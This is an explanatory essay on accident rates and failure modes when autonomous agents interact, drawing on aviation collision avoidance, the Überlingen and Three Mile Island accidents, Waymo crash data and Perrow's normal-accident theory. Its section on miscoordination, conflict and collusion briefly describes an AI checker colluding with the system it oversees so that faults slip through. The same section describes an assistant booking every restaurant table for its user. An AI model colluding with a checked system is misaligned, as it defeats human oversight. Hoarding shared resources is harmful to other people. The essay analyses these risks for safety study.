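# Accident rates and failure modes when highly capable autonomous agents interact

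## What counts as an accident between autonomous agents, and how rates are compared

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery drones, satellites that steer themselves, trading programs and AI agents, in which a large language model plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and plans again. When several agents share a road, airspace or a company's computer files, they sometimes get in each other's way. They are becoming faster and more capable. Would there be fewer collisions if every car, drone and software agent acted ten times as fast and had much better judgement?

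No one has yet measured accident rates in a population of highly capable agents. The evidence comes from fields that have long counted accidents, such as shipping, aviation and road safety, and from small experiments on AI agents. Part of the disagreement is about how to count, because the same accident record can indicate improvement or decline depending on what the analyst divides by.

### Agents, encounters and collisions

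A multi-agent system is a set of autonomous agents whose actions affect each other, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same definition and add that one agent may affect what another knows as well as what it does. Two self-driving cars from rival makers at a junction are a multi-agent system, and so are two copies of one program when each is running on its own task.

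A collision is an event in which the actions of two or more agents interfere and cause damage. The damage may be physical, as when two delivery drones descend towards neighbouring gardens, each on its own shortest path, and their rotors meet. It may also be digital. Suppose two coding agents, working for different engineers, each open a copy of the same settings file. One corrects an error that has been blocking customers' payments, and saves. The other, still working from the old copy, saves a minute later and restores the error, even though both agents did their own jobs properly. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and reported that organisations rarely connect agents to each other on purpose, but that agents serving different people in one organisation may meet through shared documents, calendars and code. There are no rules for these encounters unless someone writes them.

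An encounter is a situation in which two agents will collide unless at least one of them adjusts. Most encounters end without incident. In the rest, two drones may fail to detect each other, for instance, or both may detect the danger and dodge to the same side. Each of these is a failure mode, a distinct way a system stops doing what it should. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) distinguish failure modes from risk, which also includes how likely the failure is and how much harm it does.

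An accident between agents can happen when one leads another to fail, even if they don't get in each other's way. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues gives an invented, everyday example. A contractor asks an office chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes an accurate but incomplete request to a booking agent. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumption that travellers are executives leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

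### Encounters, and the chance of not resolving them

Most of the arithmetic of collisions rests on one identity:

accidents per hour = encounters per hour × probability that the agents fail to resolve an encounter

Since the 1970s, ship-safety engineers have estimated collision frequency by multiplying the number of collisions that would occur if every ship held its course by the probability that avoidance fails. Kaneko (2022) writes this as F = Nₐ × P꜀. *Probabilistic Collision and Grounding Analysis*, from IALA, the international body for marine navigation aids, gives an early example. In 1974, MacDuff assumed that ships were randomly distributed across the Dover Strait and calculated how many would collide if they took no avoiding action. Compared with the accident record, about 1 in 10,000 of the potential crossing collisions and 5 in 10,000 of the head-on ones had happened, because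 crews had avoided the rest.

Both figures depend on the assumption that ships are scattered at random. If the ships followed lanes instead, the number of potential collisions would change, and so would the failure probability needed to match the recorded number of collisions. A failure probability is therefore meaningful only alongside the encounter count used to derive it, so the Dover Strait figure of 1 in 10,000 can't be applied to drones.

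For satellites, *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025) gets at the encounter rate by treating them like particles in a gas:

Γ = ½ ∫ n² A v dV

Here n is the number of satellites per unit of volume, A is the target area that counts as a close approach, v is the typical relative speed, and the factor of one half avoids counting each pair twice. Encounters quadruple if the density of satellites doubles and double if the relative speed does, though speed has other effects as well. The chance of at least one encounter within a time t is 1 − e^(−Γt), so if encounters come every ten days on average, the chance of at least one in any ten days is about 63 per cent.

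Unlike gas particles, agents can act to avoid each other. The failure probability accounts for last-moment avoidance, while lanes, spacing rules and file locks prevent encounters.

The identity also implies that if a change multiplies encounters by ten, accidents will rise unless the probability of failure falls to a tenth of its earlier value. *Towards a general theory of the relationship between exposure and risk* (Elvik, 2014) gives an example with a threefold increase. A driver who meets 30,000 hazardous events a year, with 6 accidents per million events, can expect 0.18 accidents a year. If the events triple and the rate falls to 2 per million, the driver still expects 0.18. Elvik calls this "perfect learning" and does not expect to see it in practice.

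Elvik warns against treating the probability of failure as fixed when multiplying it by exposure. Exposure is the amount of activity during which an accident could happen, and the probability tends to fall as exposure rises, because people get practised at situations they meet often. Multiplying a probability from light traffic by the number of encounters in heavy traffic therefore gives a misleading estimate. Elvik's definition of exposure includes human attention, and he remarked that fully automated driving might change that. Drivers learn from near misses whether or not anyone intends it, but for a software agent the same improvement may depend on a developer collecting the near misses and training on them.

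### The choice of denominator

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by a stated amount of activity, and a comparison between agents can depend on whether that amount is a number of tasks or a length of time. Suppose a software agent completes 100 tasks a day and causes an accident in one task out of 1,000, or about 37 accidents a year. Its successor works ten times as fast, completing 1,000 tasks a day, and causes an accident in one task out of 4,000. The successor's accident rate per task is three quarters lower, but it causes about 91 accidents a year.

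Real drivers show the same pattern. Elvik cites figures for drivers aged 26 to 40, in which those who averaged 1,272 kilometres a year had 72.4 accidents per million kilometres and those who averaged 25,536 kilometres had 5.8. The second group was about twelve times safer per kilometre, but its members could expect more accidents per year (0.148 against 0.092). The two groups are different people who drive on different roads, so practice may not explain the whole gap in accidents per kilometre. Whatever the explanation, which group looks safer depends on whether accidents are counted per kilometre or per year.

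Adding more agents produces a sharper version, because encounters grow roughly with the square of traffic. Elvik combines that with an accident model in which crashes between vehicles rise with traffic to the power of 1.1. For a tenfold increase in traffic on an undivided road, his figures imply the following:

| | 1,000 vehicles a day | 10,000 vehicles a day |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters (Elvik's index) | 250,000 | 25,000,000 |
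| Accidents, relative | 1 | 12.6 |
| Accidents per vehicle, relative | 1 | 1.26 |
| Accidents per encounter, relative | 1 | 0.13 |

The busier road is a quarter more dangerous per vehicle and nearly eight times safer per encounter. Neither figure is wrong.

The choice of denominator can change which of two designs looks safer. Elvik retells Ezra Hauer's example of junctions where the signal for turning left comes on either before or after the green phase for oncoming traffic. Dividing the number of accidents by the number of turning cars makes the later signal look safer. Dividing by turning plus oncoming cars makes the two look equally safe, and dividing by the product of the two flows makes the earlier signal look safer. Elvik says it is not obvious which measure, if any, best captures the opportunity for a crash.

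For autonomous agents, it makes sense to use several accident rates and state what each is for. Accidents per encounter measure how well agents avoid each other. Accidents per task or per kilometre show a buyer how much damage to expect from a given amount of work. Accidents per year measure the total that everyone else has to live with, and the question of whether there would be fewer collisions is most plainly read as a question about this rate.

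When collisions are too rare to count, safety engineers count near misses. In aviation, a near mid-air collision means two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), fewer than one in ten of these is likely to become a collision. For air taxis, *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023) assumes about one in 200. Engineers judge an avoidance system by its risk ratio, the probability of a near miss with the system divided by the probability without it.

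Near misses can be used to compare collision rates as long as the share of them that become collisions stays the same when the agents change, and it may not. Elvik notes that drivers who think they are skilled may follow the car in front more closely. A very capable drone could likewise pass others at a distance that would alarm a human pilot, and have hundreds of near misses without a collision.

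### What "more capable" can mean

The phrase covers at least four improvements, and they pull on the identity in different ways.

An agent that acts faster brakes sooner, but it also gets through more work and may meet more agents in an hour. An agent that predicts better notices earlier where another agent is heading, which should lower the probability of failure without changing the number of encounters. There is a hint from shipping that better prediction matters. IALA reports that passenger ferries have lower collision probabilities than ordinary merchant vessels, and attributes this to navigators who know the area and to the second navigator on board.

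An agent may also work longer without supervision. Researchers measure this as a time horizon, which is the length of task an AI agent can complete with a stated probability, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. An agent with a longer horizon does more between human checks, and Reid and colleagues warn that a failure among agents can spread faster than a person can intervene. Finally, an agent may be better at dealing with other agents, which includes working out what they intend, signalling its own intentions and keeping to a convention. An agent can improve greatly in the other three ways while barely improving in this one.

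Reliability is distinct from all four. Reid and colleagues describe capability as the ability to succeed under given conditions, and reliability as the ability to succeed consistently across repeated trials. An accident rate measures accidents over repeated trials. An agent that can handle a hard encounter, and does so 99 times in 100, will still have many accidents if it faces a thousand such encounters a day.

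### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

How well an agent deals with other agents also depends on their goals. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort failures on that basis. Miscoordination occurs when agents with compatible goals fail to fit their actions together. Two self-driving cars on one road have compatible goals, for example, because a crash would harm either of them far more than a risky overtaking manoeuvre could help it. Conflict is harmful interaction between agents whose goals are at least partly incompatible. One of their examples is an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition, as when pricing programs keep prices high together.

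Competent agents can still miscoordinate. In a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, a designer can build a strong player without knowing the opponent, because the right strategy guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does. Road users have no such guarantee, because whether it is safe to drive on the left or the right depends on which side other drivers use.

Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 on different conventions for making way for an emergency vehicle. One learned the American convention of pulling over to the right, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Given the same traffic scenes, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while untrained copies failed in 2 of 40. Training each model on its own country's convention therefore made the pair much worse at clearing a path. The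 researchers created the conflict deliberately and the model is several generations old, so the 77.5 per cent failure rate is not an estimate for real roads.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. But they think greater capability may worsen conflict and collusion, because those problems come from the agents' goals. This is a judgement about incentives, and they offer no accident rates to support it.

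Collusion matters here, even though colluding agents cooperate rather than collide, because many safety schemes use one AI system to check another. If the checker colludes with the system it is supposed to check, faults that the checker should have caught will get through.

A deliberate attack is not an accident, because the attacker intends the damage. In an adversarial interaction, one agent gains by making another fail, so it chooses the encounter and looks for the manoeuvre that the target handles worst. A failure probability measured in normal traffic is therefore a poor guide to the outcome. Attacks can still cause accidents. Suppose a thief jams a drone's positioning signal to steal its parcel, and the drone drifts into another one that was passing. The jamming is a crime, but the crash is an accident because neither the thief nor the drones' owners intended it. An accurate count would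 include the crash and note its cause.

### Where opinions divide

People hold three broad views on how greater capability would affect the accident rate. The first is that capability prevents accidents, because more capable agents notice trouble sooner and resolve more of their encounters. The second is that accidents come from the structure of the system, whose parts are so closely linked that small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and that better parts would not fix this. The sociologist Charles Perrow called such accidents "normal accidents". The third is that rivalry determines the rate, because agents and their owners use any gain in ability to get ahead of each other instead of to increase safety margins.

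Five questions separate them:

- Does greater speed lower the number of collisions by shortening reaction times, or raise it by multiplying encounters?
- Does reliability improve as fast as the work that people hand to agents grows longer and harder?
- Do agents fail independently, so that one can catch another's mistake, or do they fail all at once?
- Do more intelligent agents coordinate better, including with agents they have never met?
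- What happens when their goals conflict, or when one of them sets out to make another fail?

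## The case that more capable agents have fewer accidents

More capable agents will have fewer accidents only if their ability to resolve encounters safely improves faster than the number of encounters grows. There are several reasons to think it could.

An agent that sees further and predicts better has more time to avoid a collision. If a delivery drone works out eight seconds ahead that another drone will cross its path, it can slow down a little, check that the gap is opening, and try something else if it isn't. With two seconds' warning, it has time for only one attempt. Machines also don't have the accidents that people have because they are tired, drunk or looking at their phones.

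Machines can send each other their plans directly if they share a format for doing so, whereas human drivers have to guess from indicator lights and eye contact. Kuchar and Drumm (2007) wrote in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* that a collision-avoidance device could give much better advice if it had the other aircraft's intended level-off altitude.

Machines can also share what they learn. Suppose a car meets a rare hazard, such as a lorry carrying a load of traffic lights, once in ten years. One driver will encounter it a few times in a lifetime, while a fleet of 10,000 cars will encounter it about three times a day. Once engineers correct a mistake, they can send the correction to every car.

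Finally, an agent with goals has a reason to avoid damage. A drone that crashes, for example, can't complete its delivery. This argument is weaker than the others because it covers only damage that interferes with the agent's goals. The coding agent that restored an error in a shared settings file still finished its own job. A drone whose owner penalises lateness might also accept risks that people on the ground would not.

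Airliners and driverless taxis have the best accident records for checking these arguments.

### How TCAS keeps aircraft apart

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners detects nearby aircraft and advises the pilots to climb or descend when a collision is close. The US Congress required it on large airliners after a mid-air collision at Cerritos, California, in 1986, and the first commercial units flew in 1990. Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft at least three to five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and TCAS is a last resort for when that separation has failed.

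The device sends a radio signal once a second, and transponders on nearby aircraft reply, usually with their altitude. The delay before the reply gives the distance. The device projects both flight paths forward in straight lines. If it predicts a collision within 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, it warns the pilots to look for traffic. At 15 to 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend".

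The device chooses a direction by calculating the result of each manoeuvre. It assumes that the pilot will start to respond after five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, while the other aircraft carries on as before. It picks the direction that leaves the larger gap, and then the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that keeps the aircraft far enough apart. It never advises a turn, because it can't measure the other aircraft's bearing accurately enough to choose between left and right.

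If both aircraft have TCAS, the two devices compare their choices over a data link to make sure they are opposite. If both have selected "climb", the aircraft with the lower transponder address keeps its advisory and the other switches to "descend". This solves the problem of two drones dodging to the same side without requiring any intelligence, and any tie-break rule would work as long as both aircraft used the same one.

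Kuchar and Drumm found that in simulated European encounters, TCAS cut the risk of a near mid-air collision to about 2% of the risk without it when both pilots obeyed. When one pilot did not respond, the figure was 23%.

Over eight months in 2005 and 2006, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory recorded how pilots near Boston responded to climb advisories. Only 13 per cent of the responses were as prompt and as strong as the design assumes. In 63 per cent the pilots went the right way but too slowly or too gently, and in 24 per cent they went the opposite way. Kuchar and Drumm believe that some of these pilots could see the other aircraft and judged that they were safe. Even so, the factor of 50 assumes that pilots obey perfectly, and the actual benefit was presumably smaller.

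This helps the case for automation. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* notes the same problem with pilots in Europe and examines automatic responses as a remedy. In simulations of Global Hawk, a remotely piloted military drone, the risk rose sharply once responses took longer than 10 to 15 seconds, and with long enough delays TCAS added more risk than it removed.

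The accident record is encouraging too. Kuchar and Drumm report that the yearly flight hours of jet airliners more than quadrupled between 1970 and the early 2000s, while the rate of mid-air collisions fell about tenfold, to one per 100 million flight hours. Together those changes imply that the number of collisions per year fell by roughly half. TCAS can't account for all of the improvement, because it was in service for only part of that time. Kuchar and Drumm attribute the improvement to better surveillance of air traffic and better operating procedures.

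### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev 154 with 60 passengers were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both had a working collision avoidance system (TCAS). *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators (BFU), gives the sequence of events to the second.

| Seconds before collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev 154 |
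|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | | Controller begins an instruction to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises "descend"; the crew follows about two seconds later | TCAS advises "climb"; the crew has begun to descend |
| 29 | | Controller repeats the instruction; the crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS advises a faster descent | |
| 13 | Crew reports its descent to the controller | |
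| 8 | | TCAS advises a faster climb |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS had issued a climb command, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller was working alone while a colleague rested, and noticed the conflict too late. The BFU also found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

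TCAS can reverse its advisories during an encounter. A reversal would have meant "descend" for the Tupolev, which was already descending, and "climb" for the Boeing. According to Kuchar and Drumm, only the aircraft with the lower transponder address, the Tupolev, could start a reversal. Its device did not start one because it kept calculating what would happen if the crew climbed, and until the last few seconds it predicted that the aircraft would miss each other. Giving the Boeing priority would probably not have helped, because the rules allowed a reversal only if the aircraft were at least 100 feet apart vertically, and these two stayed closer than that throughout the encounter.

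One lesson is that TCAS needed to be more capable. Researchers funded by EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, proposed making TCAS check whether an aircraft was following its advisory and removing the 100-foot condition. According to Kuchar and Drumm, the two changes together would have produced a reversal at Überlingen. They simulated encounters in which one crew disobeyed its advisory. Among the encounters where the changes made a difference, separation increased in 92 per cent, a near mid-air collision was prevented in 22 per cent, and one was caused in 2 per cent.

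The timeline can also be read as showing that TCAS contributed to the collision. The aircraft collided 1,110 feet below their shared cruising altitude of 36,000 feet. Had neither carried TCAS, the Boeing would probably have stayed at that altitude while the Tupolev followed the controller's instruction and passed about 1,100 feet beneath it. Each crew followed an instruction that would have prevented the collision if the other aircraft had stayed level.

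Überlingen was the worst case of a fairly common problem. Monitoring in Europe identified ten events, including Überlingen, in which one aircraft flew against its advisory, TCAS issued no reversal, and the aircraft collided or nearly did. EUROCONTROL estimated that this happened more than fifty times a year in Europe and might cause a collision every four years. Kuchar and Drumm estimated a similar rate, one collision every three years, with no TCAS at all. The two estimates come from different methods, so comparing them does not give the net benefit of TCAS.

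The next version, 7.1, improved the reversal logic. MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated 500,000 encounters and found that the risk ratio fell only slightly when both crews obeyed, from 1.61 to 1.59 per cent, but that the risk fell substantially in some other combinations of equipment and pilot behaviour.

### What ACAS X changed

TCAS follows fixed rules, while its successor, ACAS X, uses probabilities. Both systems do the same task and must coordinate with the other aircraft, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of whether better judgement prevents collisions.

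MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2015) describes the method. Before any flight, engineers use a computer to calculate the cost of each possible action in each possible situation, and store the results in a table. The calculation takes account of what may happen next, including the chance that a pilot won't respond. In flight, the device does not assume that it knows exactly where the other aircraft is or how fast it is moving. It gives each possible situation s a probability b(s), and chooses the action a with the lowest expected cost:

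expected cost of a = Σ b(s) × C(s, a)

Here C(s, a) is the cost in the table. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alert always has a cost of 10, and that silence has a cost of 0 if the other aircraft is on a safe path and 1,000 if it isn't. If the chance of danger is 5 per cent, silence has an expected cost of 50, so the device alerts the pilots. If the chance is 0.5 per cent, the expected cost of silence is only 5, so the device stays quiet.

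EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares the airliner version, ACAS Xa, with TCAS 7.1 in simulated encounters representing about thirty billion flight hours. The safety benefit of ACAS Xa was 16 to 24 per cent greater than that of TCAS when pilots followed their advisories, and about 47 per cent greater when one pilot did not. ACAS Xa also issued about 60 per cent fewer resolution advisories. TCAS was slightly better when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system and were flying between 5,000 and 13,500 feet.

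These results are good evidence for the capability view. Better judgement helped most when somebody failed to act as expected, which is where a fixed convention is weakest. But the tests relied on a standard model of how pilots respond and on traffic patterns mostly from 2015 and 2016, and EUROCONTROL recommended monitoring the system in service. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that ACAS Xa gained approval for European airspace in March 2025 and is replacing TCAS as airlines renew their avionics.

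When both aircraft have a collision-avoidance system, the two systems coordinate under a common standard, and the people on board have every reason to want them to work. Their success is weak evidence of how agents without a shared protocol would perform, and no evidence of what would happen if an agent were trying to cause a collision.

### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

The largest set of figures for driverless cars comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of March 2026, its cars had driven about 220.6 million miles with no human driver. Of these, 80.6 million were in Phoenix, 67.1 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 51.8 million in Los Angeles, 15.8 million in Austin and 5.4 million in Atlanta.

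Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and it counts crashes regardless of fault. The percentages and the serious-injury difference below come from Waymo, and the other two differences come from EVwire. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from rounded figures.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
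|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 94% | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| Airbag deployment | 82% | 306 | 373 | 67 |
| Any injury | 82% | 707 | 862 | 155 |

With only three serious crashes, the estimated reduction is uncertain. If such crashes happen at random and the human benchmark is exact, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 82 to 99 per cent, so even the smallest reduction in that range would put the crash rate well below the human rate.

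Figures for a single city can be much less informative. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that a typical driver covering its Atlanta mileage would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and that its own cars had none. Even if the cars were only as safe as a typical driver, there would be about a 30 per cent chance of seeing none.

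The results have held steady as the fleet has driven more. In Waymo's previous update, at 170 million miles, the reductions were 92 per cent for serious-injury crashes, 83 per cent for airbag crashes and 82 per cent for all injury crashes. But these are running totals, and more than three quarters of the miles in the newer update were already in the older one, so a recent decline in safety could take a while to show.

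The improvement extends to people outside cars. In December 2025 Waymo reported 93 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86 per cent fewer with cyclists and 82 per cent fewer with motorcyclists. Many of the crashes that the company has to report are slight. In February 2026 Waymo said that in 45 per cent of them, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile per hour. That figure excludes crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The company says it can't yet reliably compare these minor bumps with human driving.

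All of this analysis is Waymo's own, and the transport reporter Andrew J. Hawkins notes that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Waymo says the human benchmarks are for surface streets, so the comparison does not cover motorways. It also covers only the cities where Waymo has chosen to operate.

The main limitation of these figures for studying collisions between agents is that most of the other drivers a Waymo car meets are human. Some encounters end well because a person brakes or swerves to make room. Some of the crashes in the table, however, were probably the fault of a human driver and would disappear if machines drove every car. The overall rate could therefore be higher or lower on a road where every vehicle is driverless. It also doesn't measure the chance that two driverless cars will fail to avoid each other. That chance may differ between cars from one maker, which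 could make the same mistake at the same moment, and cars from rival makers, which behave differently at junctions.

### Human error in the code

Missy Cummings, an engineer who advised the American road safety regulator, argues in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum) that replacing the driver with software shifts human error from driving to programming rather than eliminating it. Coding mistakes are harder to guard against because, unlike a driver's mistakes, which are apparent at once, they can go unnoticed until the right circumstances arise.

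She also objects to the statistic, often used by supporters of driverless cars, that human drivers cause 94 per cent of accidents. The regulator said in its report that the driver's error was only the last event in the chain, and that readers should not take it as the cause. Poor lighting or a badly designed road may have come earlier, and a machine would face those as well.

Her examples date from 2021 to 2023, so they show what such errors look like but not the current state of the technology. In June 2022 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise began a left turn across oncoming traffic. Its software predicted that an approaching car would turn off, although that car was going too fast to turn. The taxi had picked a workable path and would have done better to keep going, but it stopped in the middle of the junction and the other car hit it. In March 2023 another Cruise car ran into the back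 of an articulated bus. Cruise said the software had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had rejected the laser measurements that located it correctly.

Better sensors would not have prevented the second crash, because the sensors had already detected the bus. Improving one ability may therefore do little to prevent accidents if another part of the system discards the result.

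Some failures never appear in crash statistics. Cummings describes a driver whose car was trapped among 20 Cruise vehicles that had lost contact with their operations centre. The vehicles blocked the road, but nobody collided. Driverless cars stop when they can't resolve their uncertainty, which is a sensible precaution for one car but can be a serious problem when several stopped cars block an ambulance.

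Driverless cars have a real advantage over human drivers in that engineers can correct a coding error in every car once they have found it. Cummings does not call for a ban on the cars, but she wants regulators to limit where and how they operate because she expects companies under commercial pressure to cut corners on testing. Waymo's later figures show how often its cars crash but not how many of the remaining crashes began with a software error, so they don't settle her argument about the source of error.

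Corrections also don't last forever. Cummings points out that software trained on old road conditions becomes less accurate as new vehicles, building works and traffic patterns appear. A fleet that has learned to recognise the buses in one city may misjudge those in the next, and people could not predict this from its crash rate in the first city.

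## The case that accidents come from the structure of the system

At Überlingen, two instructions that were each safe on their own led to a collision. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually produce combinations like this, no matter how good their parts are or how careful their operators are.

In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, Perrow (2001) starts from the fact that every part of a system can fail, including its design, procedures and operators. People therefore add safeguards such as alarms, buffers and spare components. Occasionally, two or more small failures interact in a way nobody anticipated, defeat the safeguards and baffle the operators. If the failures also spread quickly, they may bring down the whole system. Perrow calls this a system accident. He also calls it a normal accident, because the possibility is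 inherent in the system, even if it hardly ever happens.

Systems prone to these accidents are interactively complex, meaning their parts can affect each other in unplanned or hard-to-see ways. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another is more complex than an assembly line, because a fault in one process can upset the other. These systems are also tightly coupled, meaning one part's failure reaches others before anyone can step in. Steps must follow a fixed order, delays aren't possible, and there is little slack in supplies or staff.

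Perrow placed industries and institutions on a chart with these two properties as its axes. One example from each corner gives the idea:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams | Nuclear power plants |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing | Universities |

Perrow considered nuclear plants the most worrying because their failures are both hard to understand and hard to recover from. When a dam breaks, nobody can stop the water, but the cause is usually easy to understand. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

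AI agents that edit the same files within seconds of each other would belong near the nuclear plants. They would move closer to the universities if each agent worked on its own copy and a person merged the changes the next day.

Perrow also doubted that one organisation could have both the central control needed for tight coupling and the local control needed for complexity. Tight coupling leaves no time to consult, and only people at the top can see the whole system, but only the people close to a small, odd failure can make sense of it.

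### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed his theory after the accident on 28 March 1979 at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls it the most serious accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power. According to its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable effects on health.

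The accident began when pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators, which carried heat away from the reactor. The cooling water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to let out the pressure. The valve should have closed again after a few seconds.

| Time | What happened | What the operators understood |
|---|---|---|
| 4:00 a.m. | The pumps stop, the reactor shuts down and the relief valve sticks open | A light goes out, so they think the valve has closed |
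| About 4:03 | Emergency pumps start adding 1,000 gallons of water a minute | They think there is already plenty of water |
| About 4:05 | An operator turns off one emergency pump and cuts the flow from the other | They fear overfilling the system |
| About 4:09 | Someone finds closed valves on the backup water supply to the steam generators, and an operator opens them | They have found one fault, but not the leak |
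| 4:11 | An alarm signals water collecting in the bottom of the containment building | They don't recognise it as a sign of a leak |
| 5:14 to 5:41 | The main cooling pumps shake violently and the operators turn them off | They fear damage to the pumps and pipes |
| 6:22 | The operators close a backup valve | The leak stops after 2 hours and 22 minutes |
| 1:50 p.m. | Hydrogen explodes in the containment building | They take the thud for a ventilation damper |

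The operators did not realise until late the next day that there had been an explosion.

The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the indicator light showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close, not whether the valve had closed. The reactor vessel also had no water-level gauge. The NRC explains that the vessel was always full in normal operation, so designers had seen no need for one. The operators judged the level from the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. Steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into that tank, so the tank's level rose while the reactor was losing water. About half of the core melted, according to the NRC.

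Perrow counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and one operator later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. Even a failure that did little physical damage could make the others worse. The closed valves on the backup water supply had no significant effect on the outcome, but they distracted the operators while the leak continued.

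*Normal Accidents*, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), sums up the case: "The system caused the accident, not the operators." The record also supports a less fatalistic reading, in which better management could have dealt with two problems without rebuilding the plant. Water had leaked into the plant's compressed-air lines at least twice before, and the same fault probably stopped the pumps that morning. If the owner had fixed it, the accident might never have begun. The operators had also learned in training to worry more about too much water than too little.

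### Safety devices that cause accidents

Engineers had installed the misleading light at Three Mile Island because the relief valve had stuck open during earlier tests. This illustrates Perrow's point that a safeguard is another part of the system, which can fail in its own ways and affect the parts around it.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a more direct example. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked coolant flow, and part of the core melted.

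A spare part can make a system less reliable. Suppose a component has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year. With a spare that fails independently, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.01 per cent. But the spare needs a switch to bring it into use, and if the switch has a 2 per cent chance each year of shutting down a healthy system, the total risk is about double what it was without the spare. In this example, the spare reduces the risk only if the switch's chance of causing a shutdown is below about 1 per cent a year.

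The political scientist Scott Sagan added two ways that redundancy can backfire by changing how people behave. Staff may check less carefully because they expect someone else to catch the mistake, and managers may run the system faster because they believe it is protected. A company that assigns a second AI agent to review the first one's work could run into both problems, for instance if its engineers stop reading the code themselves.

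Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's argument about redundancy but reject his conclusion that accidents are inevitable, because redundancy is among the least effective ways to make a system safe. Engineers can instead replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or use plugs that fit only the right socket. These measures often make the system simpler. Engineers also do not have to foresee every accident to limit the damage. For example, a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone listing all the ways it might sink.

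### Organisations that rarely have accidents

Some organisations seem to be exceptions to the claim that complexity and tight coupling make accidents inevitable. From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations with good safety records. They called these operations high-reliability organisations and credited their success to training, learning from mistakes and a shared commitment to safety.

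Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described how such organisations work. Staff treat small oddities as possible signs of a larger fault and distrust simple explanations. They watch everyday operations closely and prepare to recover from mistakes. In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. Authority can therefore move as the situation changes, which is an answer to Perrow's dilemma about central and local control.

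Dulac and colleagues object that the researchers chose the wrong systems. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting handovers between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert aircraft in bad weather. La Porte and a colleague also wrote that staff in these organisations had "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", the opposite of the bafflement Perrow describes. On this view, the safety records support Perrow because they come from systems outside the dangerous corner of his chart.

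The definition of high reliability is also very generous. Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it had avoided catastrophe on tens of thousands of occasions when one could have happened. If a catastrophe were possible every second, an organisation that had one every day would still meet this definition, because it would avoid more than 86,000 others a day. Dulac and colleagues prefer to compare accident rates for a given activity over the same period, and note that the rate for aircraft carrier landings is fairly high.

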